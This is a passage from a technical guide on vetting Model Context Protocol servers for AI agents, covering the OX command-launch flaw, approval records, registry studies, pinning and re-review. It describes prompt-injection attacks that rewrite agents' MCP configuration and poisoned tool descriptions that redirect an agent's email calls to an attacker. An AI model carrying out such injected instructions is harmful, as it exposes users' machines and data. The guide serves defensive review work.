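According to ITPro, Anthropic updated its security policy after OX contacted it, advising caution with stdio and leaving responsibility with developers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now states that the kits do not defend a client against a malicious server that it starts, or a server against a malicious client. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. This passage does not quite cover OX's cases, in which an outsider chooses what an honest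 client will start.

According to the Model Context Protocol project, its Security Interest Group is considering how clients can verify the programs they launch, so the protocol may yet offer more help. Among the affected products, DocsGPT and LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models, issued patches, while Upsonic added a warning.

### Whose contract is it?

The kit has no bug under the deciding question. The Python kit's documentation describes `command` as the executable that starts the server, so the kit behaves as documented when it runs that executable. A command that deletes files does not start a server, but the kit cannot check this beforehand, so even a perfect implementation of the same interface would run it.

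The answer changes when the reviewer considers the application's contract instead:

| Software | What its contract allows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Development kit | Run the program that the application names | No bug |
| Letta AI | Connect to remote servers | Bug: the backend also starts local programs |
| Flowise | Start servers with a few permitted programs | Bug: a permitted program runs forbidden commands |
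| An agent builder whose users may run any command | Run any command | Design flaw, unless the policy trusts every user with the machine |

The NSA describes how MCP Inspector, the project's own program for testing servers, accepted unverified input that let attackers run code until version 0.14.1 fixed the problem. OX counts this as another case of the flaw it reported, but the inspector's vulnerability received a public number and a patch, while the launch function in the kits received neither.

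Anthropic has a good case that the kits contain no implementation bug. But so many teams have misused the launch function that its design is probably poor, even though it works as documented. A required setting would add only one line to a legitimate developer's code.

### Two other reports that makers declined

OX also reported to the makers of several coding assistants that injected text could change the assistants' MCP configuration. The makers of Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot did not accept this as a vulnerability, because their assistants ask the user for at least one confirmation before the change. OX objects that users may approve the edit without knowing what it contains.

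Cursor did accept a similar report when there was no such confirmation. Injected text could get the agent to add a server entry and run code on the user's machine. Cursor fixed this by stopping the agent from writing to the relevant files without approval.

The user's approval therefore has to be the main safeguard, and a reviewer should test what the approval prompt shows. MCP's rule for one-click installation is a sensible standard for this prompt too. If the prompt hides the command, the user cannot make an informed decision, and the reviewer should record a finding even if the maker has rejected the report.

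The other report concerns the chain mentioned earlier, in which a browser tool uploads a local file to an attacker's page. Zha and colleagues found it in a widely used browser-automation server, where the agent first had to open the page and click its file-selection button. The vendor initially ruled the report outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, an update to the upload tool's path handling fixed the problem.

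Zha and colleagues do not name the vendor or show that their report led to the update. Still, the case is a good reason to keep a declined finding open and repeat the test on later versions. The adopter also needed protection during those two weeks, such as a limit on the upload tool to one folder of harmless files.

### Protocol design or poor implementation?

Swetha Kumar, a security assurance engineer at Microsoft, says that any improperly implemented MCP server can become a vulnerability, but that the problem is "not the inherent design" of MCP. Kumar adds that MCP gives developers fine control over which tools an agent sees, which makes them responsible for configuring it correctly.

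The NSA lists three risks: agents that call new tools at runtime, components that trust one another's output, and context that leaks between tasks. In its view, these require rework that begins with "the design of the protocol" and continues through daily operation, and developers can't treat them as isolated problems to patch at an interface.

The two positions overlap. The NSA also says that MCP's security depends heavily on careful implementation, and Microsoft recommends placing remote servers behind its own gateway, which adds controls that MCP does not guarantee. They differ mainly over whether a protocol should leave so much to each implementer. The OX cases support the NSA's position here, because many implementers made the same mistake with the same function. But a better protocol would not have fixed `read_ticket`, the help-desk tool that never checked whose ticket it was opening.

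### What vulnerability tracking misses

Many organisations track vulnerabilities by their CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue. The MCP project obtains these numbers through GitHub's security advisory process. Some reports never enter that process because they describe behaviour the project has ruled out of scope. For example, if the only harm is that one side of a stdio connection can crash the other, the project asks for an ordinary issue report instead of a security advisory.

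More than ten products have received CVE numbers for problems that OX traced to the launch function. Those numbers are filed under the applications, so a scanner that looks up the kit's version will not find them. The same mistake in software that a company wrote for its own staff will probably never get a CVE number.

Even a published report may lack a CVE number. OX's advisory rates the LangFlow problem critical and lists all versions as affected, but gives the CVE as "Unassigned". OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow reachable from the internet. CVE numbers can also be wrong. OX's summary gives the same one for the products Bisheng and Jaaz, while its advisory gives different ones. Searching by product name as well is safer.

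The NSA recommends following vendor advisories and open-source issue trackers as well as CVEs. This would catch more public reports, but to find the same problem in its own software, an organisation has to check how that software uses the kit.

### What an adopter can do instead

The adopter's reviewer can start by listing everything the maker's security policy excludes. For instance, HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the underlying AI model and its vulnerabilities. For each exclusion, the reviewer asks who will deal with the risk in this deployment, and records a finding if nobody will.

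For local servers, Cantina advises searching the code for every place that can launch one, then tracing where the command, arguments, working directory and environment settings come from. It also recommends replacing free-form commands with a catalogue of approved servers. Suppose the help desk's support page has a form for adding tool servers. The page could accept only a short identifier and look up the command itself:

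```python
APPROVED = {
    "tickets": ("/opt/mcp/tickets-server", []),
    "articles": ("/opt/mcp/articles-server", []),
}

def server_parameters(server_id):
    command, args = APPROVED[server_id]
    return StdioServerParameters(command=command, args=args)
```

An unknown identifier now causes an error before anything runs. The catalogue should point to fixed versions of installed programs, because a command that downloads the latest package at each start could run code that nobody has reviewed. The agent must not be able to edit the catalogue. A sandbox is still worthwhile in case an approved server is malicious.

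The organisation can then track the behaviour under a number of its own, with an entry like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The support page starts any program that an employee enters as a tool server. |
| Maker's position | Intended: the kit runs the command it receives. |
| Policy | Only two administrators may run programs on this machine. |
| Control | The page accepts only identifiers from the approved catalogue. |
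| Test | On a copy, send a request directly to the backend with a command that creates an empty file. No file may appear. |
| Owner | The support page's lead programmer, who repeats the test after each update to the page or the kit. |

The tester should look for the file even if the page returns an error, since the kit can run the command and then report a failure. Sending the request directly also checks for a hidden option like the one in Letta AI, which a test through the page would miss.

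## How does an audit lead to approval, and when does the approval lapse?

An audit produces findings, and somebody then has to decide whether agents may use the server. That decision covers one version of the server, doing one job with particular credentials, so it can go out of date even if the reviewer made no mistakes.

### Microsoft's process, from declaration to gateway

In February 2026 Microsoft described how it vets MCP servers for use inside the company. The process has six stages:

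1. **Declaration.** The server's owner states which tools it offers, which kinds of data it handles or exports, how callers authenticate, where it runs and who is on call for it.
2. **Static checks.** The server's manifest has to match the declaration. Actions with side effects must require consent, and tokens must be short-lived and narrow. The server also needs a software bill of materials (a list of its components), current dependencies and code without embedded credentials.
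3. **Tests as a client.** Testers connect as an agent's client would. They save the tool descriptions and compare them with the approved contract, try prompt injection and tool poisoning, and check that destructive actions trigger a request for consent. They also confirm that the server receives only the context it needs, contacts only approved hosts and copes with heavy load.
4. **Reviews.** Security, privacy and responsible AI reviews must all be complete, and the owner must have written instructions for handling incidents.
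5. **Registry entry.** The server gets a pinned entry in an internal catalogue, from which teams choose their servers.
6. **Gateway.** Calls to a remote server pass through a gateway, a program that authenticates callers, checks their permissions, limits the rate of calls and logs them. Administrators can also use it to cut a server off.

Like most of the published checklists, these stages don't check which task needs each tool. An accurately declared `run_sql` could therefore get as far as the security review, so an organisation that copies this process should add a line to the declaration stating the task each tool is needed for.

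Microsoft has not finished building everything it describes:

| Part | What Microsoft says it does | What it says it is working toward |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keeps a catalogue of approved servers, and shows people who connect to others how to register them | Detecting unknown servers automatically, notifying the likely owner and blocking calls until vetting |
| Changed tools | Compares descriptions with the approved contract on connection, and blocks calls if they differ | Pausing only high-risk actions, then resuming them automatically after re-review |
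| Logging | Gives servers an owner, a contract and an approval record | Recording every tool call, resource access and authorisation decision from end to end |
| Administration | Applies policies at the gateway | One screen for approving, monitoring and pausing servers |

The account is inconsistent in places. Microsoft "recommends" the gateway for remote servers but also writes that there are "no direct calls". It says in one passage that changed metadata automatically triggers a re-review, but in another presents this as part of an ideal state. The process is a useful design to copy, but the article includes no results showing how well it works.

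### Who decides about each finding

A bug should block release until a programmer has fixed it and the reviewer has retested the version that will run. The person approving the server relies on its contract, and a bug means the contract is wrong about what the code can do.

If the maker of a third-party server won't supply a fix, the adopter can switch the tool off at the gateway, or block the dangerous arguments there, and repeat the attack with the block in place. If the code has an undocumented effect that the deployment policy allows, correcting the description may be enough.

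A design flaw goes to the risk owner, who has authority over the data or systems at risk and would have to answer for the harm. For the help-desk server, this is probably the head of customer support. The programmer who built the server shouldn't decide, and neither should the reviewer, who can explain the danger but doesn't know how much the company would lose without the tool. The risk owner has three options:

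- **Remove the tool** and let the rest of the server go ahead. The company did this with `run_sql`.
- **Approve it under conditions**, such as holding each reply on the ticket page until an employee has approved it.
- **Refuse the server** if the job depends on a tool whose risk the owner won't accept.

Somebody must be able to check each condition. For example, a tester can find out in a minute whether the ticket page holds a reply, but cannot check "Use with care".

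Operational weaknesses, such as an overpowered database account, go to the operator and should normally block release too.

### What the approval record contains

The record should let someone who missed the audit work out exactly what the organisation approved. After the repairs, the record for the help-desk server might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Help-desk server 1.5.0, with a hash of the installed package |
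| Tools | `search_tickets`, `read_ticket`, `send_reply`, `read_help_article` and `export_report`, with a hash of each definition |
| Credentials | A database account that can read tickets and add replies, and a token that identifies the employee and the customer |
| Permitted use | Support staff answering the customer whose ticket is open |
| Conditions | The ticket page holds every reply for approval. The assistant has no other tool servers. No agent reads the engineers' reports. |
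| Remaining risk | A customer can cause the assistant to save a false report |
| Decision | Approved by the head of customer support on 7 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The credentials entry describes permissions and must never contain the password or token. The expiry date here is the day after the target date for the next MCP version, which may change what a client or server has to check. An organisation could reasonably choose another date, but in either case the gateway should stop accepting calls when the approval expires, and a reminder should go out some weeks before, because a date recorded only in a document is easy to miss.

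The permitted use keeps an approval for one purpose from being applied to another. Suppose the billing team finds this server in the catalogue and connects it to an agent that issues refunds. The test results for `read_ticket` still apply if the version and credentials are the same. But nobody has reviewed whether the billing agent needs the tool, or what the agent could do if it can both read tickets and issue refunds. The billing team can reuse most of the evidence, but it needs its own approval decision.

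### How the government guidance compares

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives joint advice from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They released it on 30 April 2026, according to the NSA (2026). It covers whole agent systems, so it has less detail on testing a tool server than Microsoft's account does.

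The two agree on much of the approval process. The agencies recommend a registry of trusted third-party components and an approved list of tools and versions, which someone regularly verifies as secure. They also recommend that organisations name who owns the risk. Organisations should deploy agents in phases, so that an agent gains access and independence only as continued evaluation supports it.

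The agencies go further than Microsoft on whether to use an agent at all. They advise considering other ways to handle a repetitive task, including dropping the process if it has little value. They also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the help-desk assistant, because tickets contain customers' private details. The company could start with an assistant that reads only the public help articles. If it also wants the assistant to have ticket access, the risk owner should record that this departs from the guidance and explain why.

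The guidance also warns about stale "allow" decisions, in which a system checks permissions once at startup and then keeps using the answer. In its example, a support agent includes a third-party scheduling component with broad access. An attacker compromises the component and reaches account-management functions, then the billing and refund agents, because the support agent relies on old authorisation decisions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend checking authorisation for every request. A server's approval can go stale in a similar way over months if people keep relying on it after the facts behind it have changed.

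### What a registry listing is worth

Many organisations find servers through public registries, where a listing can look like an approval. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers in June and July 2025 from six registries: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP, Smithery and npm. They concluded that the registries did little to vet submissions. On MCP Store, for example, 4.25% of entries pointed to an empty repository.

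An attacker could take over some listings. Four of the registries were indexes that mostly linked to code on GitHub, and 1,379 of their links no longer worked. For 212 of those links, the GitHub account no longer existed and anyone could register its name. If an attacker did so and recreated the repository, the old listing would lead to the attacker's code. Li and Gao found another 304 accounts whose owners had renamed them. Links to the old names still redirected correctly, but only until somebody registered the old name and recreated the repository.

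Li and Gao also found 833 servers with vulnerable code. They scanned code only from the four index registries, so dividing 833 by all 67,057 servers understates the rate. The rates they report for individual registries range from 1.2% to 4.4%. They manually checked 41 flagged servers and confirmed 37.

These figures are well over a year old, and the six registries did not include the official MCP Registry, whose earliest records date from September 2025. The official registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). This makes it harder to publish under someone else's name, but it does not show whether the tools are safe, and the registry does not store tool definitions.

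### How Anthropic and OpenAI review their directories

Both companies run directories that reach a large number of users, and their current rules differ most in what happens after a server changes.

Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may choose useful servers for a closer review, in which people test every tool, and then label them "Verified". According to Anthropic, this label is not a security audit, and the developer can change the tools afterwards.

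Some of Anthropic's rules address design. It rejects a catch-all tool that can both read and change data, and it doesn't accept servers that transfer money. A reviewer can apply these rules without knowing who will use the server. But an open-ended tool that accepts any path or query can still pass this part of the review if it keeps reading separate from writing and its description names the service it calls.

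OpenAI, which distributes servers in packages called plugins, asks for more evidence at the start. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires the developer to supply five test cases that should work, three requests that the plugin should not carry out, a video and, if users have to sign in, a test account. A review team then decides whether to approve the plugin.

| Directory | Main check before listing | When a tool's definition changes | When only the server's code changes |
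|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Publisher controls the account or domain in the name | The registry has no definition to compare | The entry can stay the same |
| Anthropic, Community | Automatic scan | Developer deploys it without resubmitting | Takes effect at once |
| Anthropic, Verified | Scan, then a test of every tool | Developer deploys it without resubmitting | Takes effect at once |
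| OpenAI | Automatic scan and review with test cases | Old definition stays until the new one passes automated checks | Takes effect at once |

Anthropic says it conducts ongoing reviews of listed software, but its policy gives no schedule. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* described servers as having "no scheduled re-review", words the current version omits. Anthropic is stricter with plugins. When a developer changes a plugin's files, Anthropic scans the new version and keeps serving the old one until it publishes the replacement. It can do this because the directory tracks the plugin's files, whereas a remote server runs on the developer's machines.

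OpenAI scans published servers daily, and a new tool stays unavailable until it passes. But OpenAI keeps only the tool's definition, not a copy of the server's code, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. If OpenAI holds back an update, users' calls still go to the live server, where the new code may already be running under the old description.

An adopter can learn from a listing who published a server and what somebody checked, but still has to compare the server's tools with its own deployment policy.

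### How often servers change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole official registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Comparing successive versions of those 8,900 gave these results:

| Change between versions | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
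| At least one silent change | About 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counted as silent if the server kept its identifiers while its meaning or destination changed. Every rewritten description counted, and 36.4% of the servers had one, so much of the silent drift may be harmless editing. The 370 moves to a new host matter more, because an installed client gets no notice that its data now goes elsewhere. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

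Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a weakness, and the scanner flagged a high-severity problem in 11.14% of them. Kraishan then checked a sample of the alerts by hand to correct for false alarms. For example, the scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for exposing themselves to the network without authentication, but only 30 of 42 sampled alerts were correct, which gives 9.57% × 30/42, or about 6.8%. After the same correction for the other high-severity types, the total is roughly 7.6%. One person labelled the whole sample, and the correction doesn't account for problems the scanner missed.

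Servers with silent drift had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both may be signs of careless development, which would make drift a useful warning. But this comparison did not adjust for code size. Larger projects had more findings, and they may also publish more changes, so size could explain part of the link.

Bharti followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their entry. Kraishan's 51.1% is not directly comparable because it excludes servers with only one version. Kraishan's 4,547 changing servers are 21% of the whole registry, close to the 24.8% in Bharti's data, although the periods and definitions differ.

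### Why re-auditing the busiest servers leaves gaps

A registry that scans 19,000 servers might miss most later changes to their descriptions if it saved work by rechecking only the servers that change most often. Bharti tested this approach by ranking servers by how often they had changed during the first part of the study and selecting the top 5% for re-audit. Among servers already listed at that point, the selection included only about 20% of those whose descriptions changed later. The share was about 10% when the count also included servers that arrived afterwards.

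The ranking fails because most servers have no recorded changes to rank them by. In the first 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their descriptions. A 5% budget allows 609 re-audits, which covers nearly all the servers with any history of change, and beyond that the order is arbitrary. About half of the later description changes came from new servers, which had no history.

Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and sweeping the full catalogue, including servers nobody has flagged, at regular intervals. Hashes changed about 39 times a day across the registry. A weekly sweep would require about 2,700 checks a day, and a monthly one about 630.

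Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanning service, and so has an interest in showing that descriptions need continual rechecking. But the main results don't depend on that service, and Bharti has published the data and code behind them. Some of the scanner's counts are not public. The scanner had 747 live verdicts about descriptions that publishers had since replaced, or 4% of the total. About half were wrong from the start, because the scanner had judged an old copy of the registry. A reviewer should therefore record both when they fetched a description and when they judged it.

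The study covers only the registry's description of each server, which can be at most 100 characters long. It does not cover the longer tool descriptions that reach the model, or what the tools do. An adopter with 30 servers hardly faces the ranking problem, since a program can compare every definition each time a host connects. The more useful finding for adopters is that new servers change most often. Among servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A short first approval, perhaps of one month, would suit a new server.

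### Pinning a server and comparing its descriptions

Pinning means recording exactly what the organisation approved and refusing anything else. For a local server, the operator can pin the package's version and hash, along with its dependencies. The launch command must name that version too, because `npx` with the tag `latest` fetches the newest release whenever it runs, as Li and Gao point out.

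Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to watch for them, and the organisation needs a quick way to approve small patches. The reviewer could compare the changed code and tool definitions with the approved version, repeat the test for the bug that the patch fixes, and rerun the standard tests.

An adopter can't pin the code of a remote server, but it can pin the host name and the tool definitions. This code compares the definitions:

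```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def usable_tools(current, approved):
    return [tool for tool in current
            if approved.get(tool["name"]) == fingerprint(tool)]
```

The host passes the model only the tools that `usable_tools` returns. If the server changes `send_reply`, `usable_tools` leaves it out and still returns the other four. The host should also alert the server's owner and check for changes in any general instructions that the server sends to the model.

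The host has to make the comparison before a definition enters the model's context. Blocking calls to a changed tool is not enough, because a poisoned description can work without anyone calling the tool. In one of Li and Gao's tests, the description of an addition tool led the model to put the attacker's address into calls to a separate, legitimate email tool. The host also has to repeat the comparison each time it fetches the tool list, since a server can change descriptions after installation, as in the WhatsApp attack.

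A careless comparison will raise false alarms. Bharti's first check reported 781 outdated verdicts, but 34 were errors, because the scanner had stripped spaces from the text before hashing it and the check had not. A description that includes the current date would fail the check every day, so the maker should leave such details out.

How to treat a new server address depends on which part of it changed. Anthropic describes a provider's move from `/sse` to `/mcp` on the same host as routine. A new host may belong to someone else. When the host changes, Kraishan recommends asking users for consent again, and OpenAI requires a new plugin.

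### Events that should trigger a re-review

Some events affect only one part of the audit, so the reviewer doesn't always have to start again.

| Event | How the organisation can notice | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new or changed tool | Comparison of definitions | The full checklist for that tool, and its combinations |
| A new package version | The pinned version no longer matches | Code review, live tests and dependency checks |
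| A new host, owner or maintainer | Host check or vendor notice | Provenance, hosting and credentials |
| A broader credential | Log of permission changes | Permissions and combinations |
| Another server joins the same agent | The host's settings | Combinations |
| A new task, group of users or kind of data | Notice from the team or data owner | Need and deployment policy |
| A different model | The host's settings | Attacks through the model, and approval prompts |
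| A published vulnerability or an incident | Advisories and logs | The affected tests, with the tool switched off meanwhile |
| Expiry | The date in the record | A brief check of every step |

A program can detect the first five of these fairly reliably, but people may not report a change in the data. If customers start putting card numbers in their tickets, `read_ticket` will return them, even though its code, description and credential have not changed. The expiry date gives the reviewer a chance to find changes that nobody reported.

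### When the code changes behind the same description

Suppose an outside company runs the server that provides `read_help_article` and later adds code that sends every request to an advertising firm. The comparison still passes because the tool's name, description, schema and host haven't changed. The problem would be the same if an attacker took over the company's machine.

Repeating the live tests each week would catch some changes, particularly accidental ones. For instance, a test might show that a tool has begun to return another customer's data. But the adopter can't see where a remote server sends its requests, and a malicious operator could make the server behave properly for the test account. An attacker could also alter the code after one test and restore it before the next.

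The most dependable protection is to run a reviewed copy of the server on the organisation's own machines, behind a proxy that limits where the server can send data. This is possible only if the maker supplies the code. Otherwise, the organisation can limit the damage by giving the server a credential with few permissions and sending it as little text as possible. For example, an article number reveals much less to a dishonest operator than the customer's whole message.

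The joint government guidance recommends cryptographic attestation for agents, in which an agent proves it is running the expected code. A similar proof from remote tool servers would narrow this gap. But the server's operator would have to take part, and the adopter would still need to review the code that the proof identified.

### Does review drive teams to unapproved servers?

Developers can connect a new server in minutes, so they have a strong reason to skip a review that takes six weeks. An unapproved server gets no tests, no pinned version and perhaps no log. If enough teams skip the review, a demanding one could leave an organisation less safe than a lighter review that people use.

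Microsoft responds by making the approved route easier. Staff can pick a vetted server from the catalogue without a new review, and developers get templates and a "ten-minute preflight" check to run before submitting code. In one of Microsoft's examples, a support team chose an approved connector for case histories and shipped a first version before lunch. Requirements also vary with risk. Microsoft allows its own trusted servers in developer environments, but riskier connections need a named owner and the full set of reviews.

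Microsoft reports that reviews are faster and that there are fewer unapproved servers, but it gives no figures for either and is describing its own programme, so this is weak evidence that the approach works. In the directories, faster approval can mean less review. Anthropic can list a Community server after only an automatic scan, while OpenAI sends each new plugin to a review team and declines to estimate how long that will take.

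A small organisation can get some of the same benefit with a temporary approval. A team that wants a new server could use it for two weeks in a sandbox, with invented data and no connection to company systems, while the reviewer works through the checklist. The team can start at once, and the reviewer learns what the team actually uses the tools for. The approval must end automatically, because a team that has built something useful will want to keep it running.

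The organisation can also check whether its review is leading people to bypass approval by tracking the median time from request to decision and the number of unapproved servers that each network scan finds. If both rise together, the review is probably too slow, and the reviewer should first look for low-risk servers that could go through a shorter review.
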